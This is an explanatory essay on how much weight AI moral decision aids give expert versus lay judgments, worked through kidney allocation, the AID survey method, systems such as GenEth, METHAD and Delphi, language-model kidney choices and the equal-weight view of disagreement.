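# How much weight expert moral judgments should get against lay ones in AI decision aids

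## Moral decision aids and the people they learn from

A moral decision aid is an AI system that predicts or recommends a moral judgment but leaves the decision to a person. Researchers build one by fitting a model to people's judgments about hard cases. Much of this work concerns which of two patients should get a kidney when both need one. A philosopher, a neuroscientist and a computer scientist have studied that choice together for years, and according to the podcast Stories of Impact, OpenAI funds part of the project. Anyone who builds such an aid has to decide whose judgments it learns from and how much each person's judgment counts when people disagree.

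Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, begin with a kidney surgeon who woke at 3 a.m. to the news that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney, because the chances of a successful transplant were falling. He was groggy, had no time to read charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

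An aid for this surgeon would have learned in advance from his own choices in hundreds of conflicts between patients. He would have made those choices when calm and with time to think, as described in slides from the National Academies. Suppose that at 3 a.m. he leans towards patient A. The aid then reports which patient he would choose if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. If the answer is also A, he has some reason to be more confident, but if it is B, he has reason to stop and think again, and perhaps to consult the hospital's ethics committee if there is time.

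American surgeons seldom have this much freedom to choose. For each deceased donor's kidney, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national allocation rules, ranks the compatible patients in a list called a match run. The organisations that recover organs must make their offers in that order. Under a provision against wastage, only transplant programs may put an organ into someone other than the patient who accepted it, according to an OPTN notice passed on to hospitals in The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025). But the people who write allocation rules face a general version of the surgeon's moral choice, with more time to decide and more patients at stake.

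### Predicting, establishing and deciding

The aid predicts people's moral judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they are not trying to build an AI that announces what is truly right or wrong. They treat the judgments people would make under good conditions as evidence of what is right, and they accept that this evidence can mislead. Suppose 70 percent of respondents would give a kidney to the younger of two patients. Concluding that the younger patient ought to have it requires a further premise, perhaps that these respondents tend to get such questions right or that they are entitled to settle them. Much of the dispute over how much weight to give experts is about that premise.

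The prediction also depends on the data its builders use. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models on American match-run records to flag kidneys that the usual sequence would probably fail to place. They warn that past decisions show what people did, which may differ from what they should have done. A model trained on those records learns the transplant system's habits, including its old biases. A moral decision aid instead learns from people's answers about who *should* get the kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models kidney cases from earlier research and found that their answers differed systematically from human judgments, so asking a general-purpose chatbot is no substitute for asking people.

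An aid that gives advice leaves the decision to its user. "The doctor still has to decide," Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Sinnott-Armstrong imagined a hospital committee with ten cases and one hour. The members write down their provisional answers, compare them with the aid's, and spend the hour on the two cases where the answers differ. They may decide that they overlooked something, or that the aid is wrong, in which case they enter a correction so that it predicts their answers better next time.

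Members of the public seem to want the same limit. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 American adults about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. But one interviewee liked the idea of following the computer's recommendation and so being spared "regret or guilt". A tired surgeon might well be tempted to do the same, and to that extent the judgments behind the recommendation would in practice settle some cases.

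### Who counts as an expert

A decision aid has to weight people's judgments when it learns from several people and must give one answer, but not when it learns only from the surgeon who uses it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg plan to survey the general public as well as doctors and hospital administrators, and they note several competing ways to combine models of individuals into a model of a group. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits a separate model to each participant because moral judgments about kidney allocation vary so much between people. A hospital that wanted a single recommendation would still have to combine these models.

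The word "expert" covers people with very different training. A domain expert has professional knowledge of a field. A transplant surgeon, for example, can estimate how long a new kidney will work in a 70-year-old. An ethicist has training in moral philosophy or bioethics and can set out the arguments for and against giving younger patients priority, but may know little about how well transplanted kidneys work. A hospital ethics committee includes both kinds of expert and sometimes a member of the community.

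Committees also have flaws. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, members rarely have time to review all the information, meetings are often too short for everyone to speak fully, and some members get a better hearing than others whose views are just as valid. A committee therefore already gives some members' views more weight than others', though nobody chose those weights. Sinnott-Armstrong, who has sat on such committees, recalled in the Templeton interview that he would still be unsure of the consensus they reached in a tough case.

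Lumping these groups together would hide real disagreements. Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Krütli and others in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public differed significantly in the organ allocation policies they preferred. They also cite interviews in which nephrologists (kidney doctors) prioritised patients' health and preferred to leave the social questions to policymakers. But some doctors do want such questions considered in medicine. Everett, Maslen and colleagues (2021) found, in *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility*, that a large proportion of doctors in both countries favoured taking a patient's personal responsibility into account when resources are scarce.

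A lay judgment is a moral judgment by a member of the public who is neither a domain expert nor an ethicist, such as a bus driver's view that a parent of small children should get priority for a kidney transplant. By this definition, a dialysis patient is also a lay person, even if she knows a lot about dialysis.

### Weight, reliability and correction

A *weight* is how much one person's or one group's judgment counts in the aid's output. (Builders also speak of the weight of a patient's age or waiting time, which is a different quantity.) The aid's recommendation can depend on whether weights are set per person or per group. Suppose an aid learns from 20 surgeons and 980 members of the public. Sixteen of the surgeons, or 80 percent, would give the kidney to patient A, while 60 percent of the public would give it to patient B. With equal weight per person, A has the support of 16 surgeons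 and 392 lay people, which is 40.8 percent of the total, so the aid recommends B. With equal weight per group, A's support is the average of 80 and 40 percent, which is 60 percent, so the aid recommends A. Each surgeon then counts 49 times as much as each lay person. Both schemes can be described as "equal" treatment, so a builder who promises only equality has not specified which patient the aid would favour.

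*Reliability* is the probability that a person's moral judgment is correct, if there is a correct answer. A surgeon with a reliability of 0.8, choosing many times which of two patients should get a kidney, would choose correctly about 80% of the time. The builder of a decision aid assigns weight to people's judgments, and might have reasons for giving them weight that are unrelated to reliability.

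An *ideal observer* is an imagined judge who is informed, rational and impartial. Such a judge would know both patients' prospects, keep all the details in mind and favour neither patient. Because no such person is available to survey, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to approximate one with *corrected judgments*, the judgments people are predicted to make without ignorance, confusion or bias. For example, a respondent might pass over a patient because he thinks her skin cancer, now in remission, will soon kill her. If he would choose her after learning that her outlook is good, choosing her is his corrected judgment.

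In the Templeton interview, Sinnott-Armstrong defined bias as judging on grounds that you yourself think you should not use, so the standard for correcting a judgment comes from the person who made it. Two people can both be free of bias in this sense and still disagree. His example was a murderer who needs a kidney. He imagined North Carolina deciding that the criminal record should count against the patient and California deciding that it should not. He did not want to tell either state that it was wrong, and thought the two might learn from each other's experience over the years.

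### What exchanges count and what respondents would count

One such disagreement arises in kidney exchanges. A wife needs a kidney and her husband would give her one, but their blood types don't match. A brother needs a kidney, and his sister can't give him hers for the same reason. If the sister's kidney suits the wife and the husband's suits the brother, the two pairs can swap. A large pool has so many possible swaps that exchanges use algorithms to choose among them, and the algorithms need a rule for setting priorities.

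The rules are mainly medical and practical. The table in OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) gives points for time spent waiting, blood types and antibodies that make a match hard to find, and registration at the same hospital or in the same region. Patients under 18 and past living donors get extra points. A patient whose partner has already donated a kidney but who received none in return gets a million points. The table has no entry for past drinking, dependents or criminal record.

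Many lay people would add some of these. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. These were some of the answers:

| Feature of the patient | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
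|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health apart from kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

The question was open-ended, so the counts measure what came to participants' minds, and the researchers had offered age as an example. They suspect that more people would have said yes to criminal record if asked about it directly. Later surveys, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe as preliminary, asked about particular features directly. Most participants thought that smoking and the abuse of drugs or alcohol should matter, whether before or after the diagnosis. They were divided on dependents and crime. So the lay case against the official criteria is strongest on past drinking.

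Freedman and colleagues then had 289 people choose between two imaginary patients at a time. They usually preferred a light drinker with skin cancer in remission to an otherwise healthy patient of the same age who had five alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis. The team ran a simulated exchange that used such preferences only to break ties between solutions with equally many transplants. About 61.7 percent of patient-donor pairs found a match with or without the tie-breaking, but with it, patients of the most favoured type (young, light-drinking, healthy) found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured type.

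The interviews by Keswani and colleagues show why more medical knowledge might settle only part of the question. Some people counted past drinking against a patient because they doubted he would look after a new kidney, and others because they held him responsible for the drinking. A surgeon can say a good deal about whether a patient will look after a kidney, but it is much less clear that a surgeon knows more than a layperson about whether to hold him responsible. Freedman and colleagues similarly note that medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children.

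The points table is a policy and may not reflect what experts think. Evidence from the Norwegian and British doctors suggests that medical opinion on responsibility may be closer to lay opinion than official criteria are. Mechanical Turk workers, meanwhile, are a poor stand-in for the public. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), which also used such workers' judgments, recommends a more representative sample in future and suggests that builders might "perhaps privilege preferences expressed by domain experts and stakeholders". The suggestion leaves open how much extra weight those preferences should get and what would justify it.

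Suppose an aid has learned from fair samples of surgeons, ethicists and the public, and the groups favour different patients. To name one patient, the aid must give each group a weight, which may be zero. Which weights should its builders choose, and on what grounds? Or should the aid report the disagreement to the surgeon and leave the weighing to him?

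## Where expert opinion gains or loses weight as an aid is built

Before an aid's builders combine the judgments of different groups, they make a series of choices that give experts more or less influence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's step-by-step description of their method, Artificial Improved Democracy (AID), shows where this happens. The method is based on surveys of the general public, and a computer program carries it out, trying to improve on the answers by correcting common errors. Experts can take part too, since the general procedure begins by asking "the folk or experts" to describe moral problems.

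A builder could program in a moral theory and let the computer apply it to each patient. This would give nearly all the weight to ethicists who hold that theory and none to those who hold a rival one. Or the builder could have a computer look for patterns in the wording of thousands of cases that people have judged. This approach needs no ethicist, but it requires an enormous amount of data, and the resulting system cannot give patients reasons that they would recognise as reasons. AID is a compromise that takes categories such as age or time on the waiting list from people and uses machine learning to find out how much each category matters to them.

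### Which features may count

AID starts with a survey that asks which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. Respondents in later surveys can choose only on the basis of features that made this list. In the study by Freedman and colleagues, for example, two researchers sorted the answers of 100 lay people into categories and discarded those that the American exchange already used, such as medical compatibility. They then kept only the three most common categories. Dependents came fourth, so the 289 people in the next survey could not favour a patient for having small children.

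Next, the builders edit the list. People describe the same feature in different words, and someone who spends a few minutes on a survey may forget features she would consider relevant. To fill the gaps, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest adding features that philosophers and other ethicists have proposed. An ethicist can therefore add a feature that no respondent named, but she can't make respondents care about it. If she adds whether a patient has ever given blood, and people choose the same patients whether or not the description mentions it, the fitted model will give that feature a weight of about zero. Leaving a feature out has more influence than adding one, because respondents have no way to respond to a feature they are never shown.

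As a safeguard, the builders show the edited list to new participants, who say whether each feature is relevant and whether they would add or remove any. This produces separate lists of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, add that when people's choices depend on something they say should not count, such as race, the builders should change the model to fit the consensus.

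But experts and lay people may not share a consensus. Suppose 50 transplant professionals and 950 lay people judge the list, and all the professionals reject the same feature, which 70 percent of the lay people accept. Overall, 66.5 percent accept it, so a builder who looks only at the total would hardly notice that the professionals were unanimous. Requiring a majority in each group would give the professionals a veto.

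### From choices to a model of each person

The builders now write cases in which the features conflict. In one example from Skorburg and colleagues, patient A is 34, has two dependents and used to have three alcoholic drinks a day, while patient B is 46, has one dependent and never drank. The number of possible pairs grows quickly as features are added. Three features with two values each make 8 kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and Freedman and colleagues asked every respondent about all 28. Six such features make 2,016 pairs, and nine make 130,816. The builders therefore have to select a small share of the pairs, and a disagreement between surgeons and lay people will show up only if some of those pairs set the features they weigh differently against each other.

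Freedman and colleagues pooled all 8,092 choices in a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each kind of patient *i* a positive score *p*ᵢ and predicts that a respondent will pick *i* over *j* with probability

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

A young light drinker with no other health problems scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that about 81 percent of people would choose the healthy patient (1 divided by 1.236). Each respondent made 28 choices, so all respondents had equal weight. Because the model pools all 289 people into one set of scores, a minority with consistently different priorities has little effect on those scores.

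The exact scores mattered little, partly because the exchange used them only to break ties. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the simulated exchange matched patients in nearly the same proportions. Adding surgeons to this survey would have changed the outcome only if their answers had reversed the order of two kinds of patient. An aid that compares two patients directly also needs only an order, but if it reports how strongly people favour one patient, the size of the gap between the scores matters as well.

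AID fits a separate model to each person, which preserves minority views, but a model can be wrong about the person it represents. Many projects have used linear models, which give a patient a fixed number of points for each dependent or year of waiting and add them up. The interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that people often do not think this way. Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise did not count features in proportion to their size. Some saw no difference between one dependent and two. Others thought that waiting time mattered only after about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A few counted a patient's children only if the children were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

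Suppose a respondent thinks that having dependents is worth three extra years on the waiting list, regardless of how many. A linear model might represent her as giving two years' credit per dependent. Patient A has three dependents and has waited four years, while patient B has one dependent and has waited six. She would choose B, because both patients have dependents and B has waited longer. The model gives A 10 points and B 8, so it predicts that she would choose A, and the aid counts that prediction as her vote.

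Errors like this could affect one group more than another. Keswani and colleagues interviewed only members of the public, so their study cannot show whether simple models fit surgeons any better. They might, if surgeons are used to ranking patients by points. The aid would then represent expert opinion more accurately than lay opinion, for reasons unrelated to the quality of either. More flexible models would reduce the problem, but the researchers note that rule-based models might need too many rules to be practical and that neural networks are hard to inspect.

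Simple models also miss changes of mind. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the conversation, two of them about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their choice. A survey that records one click per pair doesn't distinguish hesitant answers from firm ones. AID's survey lets people flip a coin between the two patients, which is meant to capture some of this hesitation.

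### What experts decide when builders correct the answers

AID then tries to predict what each person would say without ignorance, confusion or bias. To measure the effect of ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose giving participants different amounts of information, from none to a lot, and comparing their choices. Statistical methods for predicting informed opinion have their own problems, but even a perfect method would need someone to decide what information to supply. For kidneys, that would mostly be domain experts. Surgeons' estimate of how long a transplanted kidney lasts in a former heavy drinker could shift hundreds of lay answers, even if the data included no surgeon's moral judgment.

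Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer the more informed judgment only when the new information is relevant and the respondent herself sees it as relevant. A surgeon can tell her how long the kidney is likely to last, but she may still decide that the number of years shouldn't settle the matter.

Builders have more room for judgment when they correct for confusion. They might describe each patient by three features in some cases and by nine in others. A respondent who gives great weight to dependents only when she sees nine features may be overwhelmed, or the other six may give her a good reason to do so. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two are hard to tell apart. A builder who assumes that surgeons have reasons and lay people get confused would correct the lay answers and leave the surgeons' answers alone. Everyone would still have one vote, so the weights could look equal,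 but only the surgeons' votes would match their original answers.

To reduce bias, the builders can hide features such as race and religion from respondents. They can also look for indirect effects, for example through postcodes, and adjust the model to remove them. Most respondents agreed that such features should not count. But the aid would correct anyone who disagreed by a standard they did not hold, even though it is meant to help people apply their own standards.

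### Fifty professionals and 950 lay people

The builders combine the individual models only at this stage, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open how they should do it. Suppose nobody disputes the features, cases or corrections in the earlier imaginary survey of 50 transplant professionals and 950 lay people. Eighty percent of the professionals and 40 percent of the lay people would give the kidney to patient A. If every person counts equally, A has the support of 40 professionals and 380 lay people, or 42 percent of the total, and the aid recommends B.

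Let *w* be the professionals' weight as a group, so that the lay people's weight is 1 − *w*. Support for A is then

0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.4*w*.

This exceeds one half only when *w* is greater than 0.25. At 0.25, the 50 professionals share a quarter of the weight and the 950 lay people share three quarters, so each professional counts as much as about 6.3 lay people. To recommend A, the builders would have to defend giving each professional even more weight than that.

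They could also get the same result without mentioning weights. If they recruit fewer lay people or more professionals, A wins under a rule of one person, one vote:

| Professionals | Lay people | Votes per professional | Support for A | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 1 | 42.0% | B |
| 50 | 950 | 7 | 50.8% | A |
| 50 | 140 | 1 | 50.5% | A |
| 320 | 950 | 1 | 50.1% | A |

In every row of the table, 80 percent of professionals and 40 percent of lay people support A. Choosing how many people to survey from each group is therefore a decision about weight, even if the builders don't think of it as one. A random sample of 1,000 American adults would probably contain no transplant professionals, so a survey of that size that includes 50 of them raises their weight from almost nothing to 5 percent.

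The number of questions each person answers can have the same effect. Surgeons might agree to answer 140 questions each, while lay people on a paid survey site answer 20. If the builders pool all the answers in one model, as Freedman and colleagues did, each surgeon gets seven times the weight of a lay person. In this example, that is enough to change the recommendation to A. Fitting one model per person and giving each model one vote avoids this.

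A sample of 50 is also small. Its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the true level of support for A among professionals could easily be 69 or 91 percent. For A to win, the professionals' group weight would have to exceed about 34 percent in the first case and about 20 percent in the second. Recruiting more professionals would narrow this range, and it need not give them more weight as long as the builders fix the group weights separately from the number of people they survey.

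### Whose judgments earlier systems used

Earlier systems mostly decided how much weight to give experts by taking judgments from a single source. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) works out a principle from cases judged only by ethicists. One set of cases concerns whether a car's automatic control should take over from the driver. For each case, an ethicist lists the relevant features, rates how far each action satisfies or violates the duty attached to each feature, and decides which action is better.

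The program GenEth derives a rule from an ethicist's verdicts on individual cases. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist judges that the car should take control. Taking control rates 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone rates −1 and 1. In another case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver alone. From these two cases, GenEth derives the rule that one action is better than another if it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane, or if it scores no more than 1 point lower on staying in lane and no more than 1 point lower on autonomy. As the ethicist enters more cases, the program revises the rule until it fits all the verdicts.

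Anderson and Anderson wanted a consensus of ethicists behind these verdicts, and they held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This gives dissenting ethicists something close to a veto and leaves lay people without a say, even when a large majority of them agree. In a test, ethicists agreed with the system's answers to 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 percent. That is good evidence that the system had learned what ethicists think, but the test did not measure whether anyone else would agree. A system built this way for allocating kidneys would also make no recommendation about past drinking if ethicists disagreed about it.

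Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, turned to hospital ethics committees. Their algorithm, METHAD, advises whether to go ahead with a treatment. A user enters up to 20 details, such as the likely gain in life expectancy and how capable the patient is of making decisions. A network of weighted links produces a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). The patient is usually a lay person, and the patient's wishes are among the details, but the training data do not include other people's lay judgments about what to do. The team also left out the principle of justice, because countries differ so much over how to distribute medical resources, so METHAD could not choose between two patients who need the same kidney.

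The METHAD team considered surveying the public but decided that surveys could not capture the detail of real clinical cases. This objection concerns the format and does not imply that the public judges badly. The team instead used 69 cases from published collections. Where a collection did not suggest an answer, the team's own ethicists filled in what a committee would most likely decide, so some of the weight that seems to go to committees in general goes to the ethicists of one institute. METHAD agreed with the textbooks and the team's ethicists on 75 percent of the cases it had not seen in training.

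METHAD had particular trouble with competent patients who refused a very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood, and was much too favourable to treating them against their will. The team responded by adding more variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive, which raised the weight of that principle. A builder can raise the weight of a group in the same way, by recruiting more of its members. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that METHAD's concepts are poorly defined and that people from different cultures may understand a word like "autonomy" differently. If so, users who can see the weight given to autonomy still don't know exactly what they are agreeing to.

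Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, welcome METHAD's visible weights, because a committee that rejects its advice can say which value it would weigh differently. Their main criticism is that METHAD can at best copy ethics committees. An AI that looks for lung cancer can outperform radiologists because it learns from scans whose correct diagnosis became clear later, including scans in which radiologists had missed a cancer. No later finding shows whether a committee's moral verdict was correct. They add that textbook cases tend to be easy, and that the trade-offs people accept in them may not apply to hard cases. They concede that training an algorithm on many committees might reduce the effect of any single committee's mistakes.

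They suggest training an AI on very large samples of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases. It might then combine many considerations in a long case, where human attention and memory fail. This answers Meier and colleagues' worry about detail, but it still leaves no check on accuracy, because no later test reveals whether the public was right about a moral question either. The argument for lay data here is that it can be plentiful and that people can judge simple cases well. In a fuller version of the proposal, builders would bring the public's intuitions into line with ethical principles and theories, and revise some of the principles too. Ethicists would presumably do much of that work and so regain some of the weight the surveys had given to the public.

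Freedman and colleagues had already used lay judgments to allocate kidneys, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, applied them to everyday situations. Their system, Delphi, was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On unseen examples from the same collection, it matched the crowd's answer 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. These figures measure how well each system predicts the crowd's judgments. Jiang and colleagues intended Delphi to describe people's judgments and regarded that as only part of what an ethical system needs. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they thought that principles of justice should sometimes overrule widely held beliefs. Someone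 would have to choose those principles, and if experts did, their judgments could overrule lay ones even in a system trained only on lay examples.

### How language models acquire their weights

People now ask general-purpose language models for moral advice, and no one at a hospital chose how much weight those models give expert opinion. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, in which a person's influence depends largely on how much they and people like them have written. They then adjust the model, often by asking people to rate or compare its answers. These raters resemble AID's survey respondents, but the developer chooses the questions, writes the instructions and decides whom to hire. If most raters are lay people and nobody records which of them are doctors, the builder of a kidney aid cannot tell how much expert opinion went into the model.

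Developers also write documents that describe how a model should behave, and use them in training. The employees and advisers who write such a document may have more influence than thousands of raters. Some companies have asked members of the public to propose principles or vote on them. How much weight this gives the public depends on who takes part and how many of the results the company adopts.

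Experts can also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's answers. *MoReBench* (2025) is a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, 64 percent of whom had doctorates, wrote the criteria. One expert wrote each scenario's rubric and another reviewed it. The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important), with no input from lay people.

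The rubrics mainly reward reasoning, such as noticing the relevant considerations and explaining how they interact. To check that the rubrics did not favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ethicists can thus be given full weight on what counts as good reasoning without dictating the verdict. Their criteria can still influence it, because requiring an answer to mention a patient's children makes the children more likely to affect the conclusion. *MoReBench* is a test, so it affects a model's advice only if developers train their models to do well on it or on similar rubrics.

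The resulting weights can differ from those of the people an aid is meant to represent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared human choices with those of nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may choose differently.

When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually sided with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them. The models differed more from people when features conflicted. People in Freedman and colleagues' survey generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, but many models did the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the light drinker, whatever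 the patients' ages and health. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

The models' answers also understated how much people disagree. In the 14 cases that tested age, drinking and dependents, people went against the majority in about 17 percent of their choices, while the reported figures for the models ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percent. When the researchers offered a coin flip, people used it much more often than the models did. A surgeon who asked one of these models the same question several times might keep getting the same answer and conclude that the case was clear, even if a substantial minority of people would have chosen the other patient.

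A fairly small amount of human data can change a model's weights. The researchers used 3,960 choices by 132 people to train four open models further. The best, Qwen3 14B, predicted 58 percent of the same people's other choices before this training and 77 percent after it. A simple decision tree trained only on these choices predicted 78 percent. The trained models also began to choose the coin flip, but mostly when the person had made a definite choice. The same procedure would work with choices by 132 surgeons. A hospital that adapts a language model into a decision aid therefore has to decide whose few thousand choices to use, and that decision could outweigh much of what the model learned from the developer's raters and documents.

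## The argument that equal information should mean equal weight

A hospital that has collected choices from both surgeons and the public might count the surgeons more because they know more medicine. But it could also tell the public what the surgeons know. If lay people still disagree after that, the surgeons' knowledge no longer explains the disagreement, and the hospital needs some other reason to side with them. Written out in steps, the *equal-information argument* is:

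1. Builders should give one person's moral judgment more weight than another's only if they have a reason to.
2. The reason to give experts more weight is that they know more of the relevant facts.
3. Builders can give lay people those facts, or predict what lay people would judge if they had them.
4. So an informed lay judgment should have the same weight as an expert's.

The weight here is per person, so the 950 lay people in the earlier survey would heavily outnumber the 50 professionals. The professionals' choice could still win. If learning the medical facts raised lay support for patient A from 40 to 49 percent, A would have just over half of the total. The professionals would then have changed the result by informing the public, without getting extra votes.

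The argument also shows that builders could easily count surgeons' medical knowledge twice, by correcting lay judgments for missing medical facts and then giving surgeons extra weight for knowing those facts.

### Where the premises come from

This argument is reconstructed mostly from claims made by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who do not state its conclusion. They would correct everyone's judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias by the same standard, whether the person is a surgeon or a bus driver. They write that experts' judgments are sometimes superior, but that "the public is not always as misguided as many elites assume" and that experts sometimes learn from the public. The case for equal weight needs the further premise that experts' judgments are superior only when the experts know more.

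Sinnott-Armstrong came a little closer in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's interviews, *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?* When asked whose morality should go into a machine, he answered, "Corrected views of the group." His example of a group was the people of North Carolina, and he gave no special place to the state's surgeons and philosophers. But he did not say how to combine the members' views if they still differed after correction.

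His colleagues have treated that as an open problem. Skorburg and colleagues would ask experts and lay people the same questions and compare the answers, but they propose no weights. In 2017 the team asked, "Whose preferences should count and what should be the voting rule used?" Conitzer, the team's computer scientist, quoted that question in slides from 2023. The book *Moral AI* (2024), by Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, has a chapter on building human morality into AI, with kidney allocation as its main example. A review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, summarises the chapter but mentions no rule for weighting experts against the public.

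The philosopher Richard Chappell defends more explicitly the premise that experts' advantage is factual. On his blog, *Philosophy, et cetera* (2021), he argues that scientists "have no expertise in evaluating trade-offs". They know the descriptive facts that any good decision needs, but in his view that knowledge is not enough to decide what to do. Anyone who blindly defers to doctors also takes on moral assumptions that the doctors may never have examined. One of his examples is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. Doctors may call such a trial too risky even though they understand the risk no more accurately than its supporters do.

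A surgeon who says a kidney would be "wasted" on a 70-year-old similarly combines an estimate of how long it would last with a view about how much those years matter. Chappell's point is a good reason to take only the estimate from the surgeon. But it doesn't by itself justify adopting the public's view of how much the years matter, since he also thinks most people have a wide range of conservative biases.

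Other researchers simply assume equal weights. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, imagines an AI system that makes decisions for people who disagree about morality. She assumes "for simplicity" that everyone affected gets the same weight, and defers the question of how much weight each person should get. That is reasonable because her paper is about whether such a system should apply a moral theory, look for a compromise or treat people's views as evidence of the moral truth.

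The defence of equal weight depends on what the system is for. If it seeks a compromise between people, equal weight might be fair however reliable they are. If it treats their judgments as evidence, equal weight makes sense only if they are about equally reliable, or if nobody can tell who is more so. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the moral judgments of several language models and reports that a single outlier could badly distort a plain average, which assumes that all the models contribute equally. The equal-information argument treats judgments as evidence, so anyone making it has to show that informed lay people are not outliers of this kind.

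### Weighting by knowledge instead of title

If knowing more is the only reason to give someone's judgment extra weight, then people who know more should get it, whatever their job. An uninformed bus driver and an ethicist who has never read about transplants should both get less weight than a transplant surgeon on a question that depends on how long a kidney will last. A dialysis patient who follows the research might get more weight than the driver or the ethicist, and on some questions more than a heart surgeon.

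Choosing experts by their credentials is common because it is easy. *MoReBench* looked for people with a PhD relating to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. This may be a sensible way to find people who can write criteria for good moral reasoning. But a doctorate on Kant's ethics gives a hospital very little evidence that its holder knows how age affects the success of a transplant.

Builders could measure knowledge directly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest asking participants questions that reveal how much they know about the situation. They want to estimate how ignorance affects people's choices, but a builder could use the same answers to set weights, giving someone who got nine out of ten questions right more weight than someone who got four. It would usually be better to teach the second person the other six answers. People with more schooling would probably do better on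 the test, and weights based on it would give them more influence even when none of the tested facts mattered. Weighting by knowledge is therefore best kept for cases where builders can neither inform people nor predict what they would say if informed.

The same reasoning requires builders to inform the experts. A surgeon may not know how a single parent on dialysis arranges care for her children, which matters if the aid takes dependents into account. If lay respondents know such things and surgeons don't, the surgeons' judgments need correcting.

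### What it takes to be a peer

Philosophers have written a lot about how far you should change your mind when a sensible person disagrees with you. Much of this work concerns *epistemic peers*. Your epistemic peer on a question is someone as likely as you to be right about it, usually because you both have equal evidence and equal ability to assess it. The builder of a moral decision aid has a similar problem, but has to judge a disagreement between two other people, a surgeon and a lay respondent.

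In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the *equal weight view*, which holds that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. He imagines two friends who consider each other equally good judges of horse races. They watch a race, and one thinks Horse A won while the other thinks Horse B did. Suppose the first friend were entitled to be 70 percent confident that he is right. After many such disagreements, without ever finding out which horse won, he could conclude that he had been right about 70 percent of the time and was clearly the better judge. That would be absurd, because all he has learned is that they often disagree.

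Builders could make the same mistake by assuming that surgeons are right in most of their disagreements with lay people, and then treating the long list of disagreements as proof that lay people judge badly. Elga's example is a good defence of the premise that extra weight needs a reason, and it shows that the reason must be independent of the disagreement.

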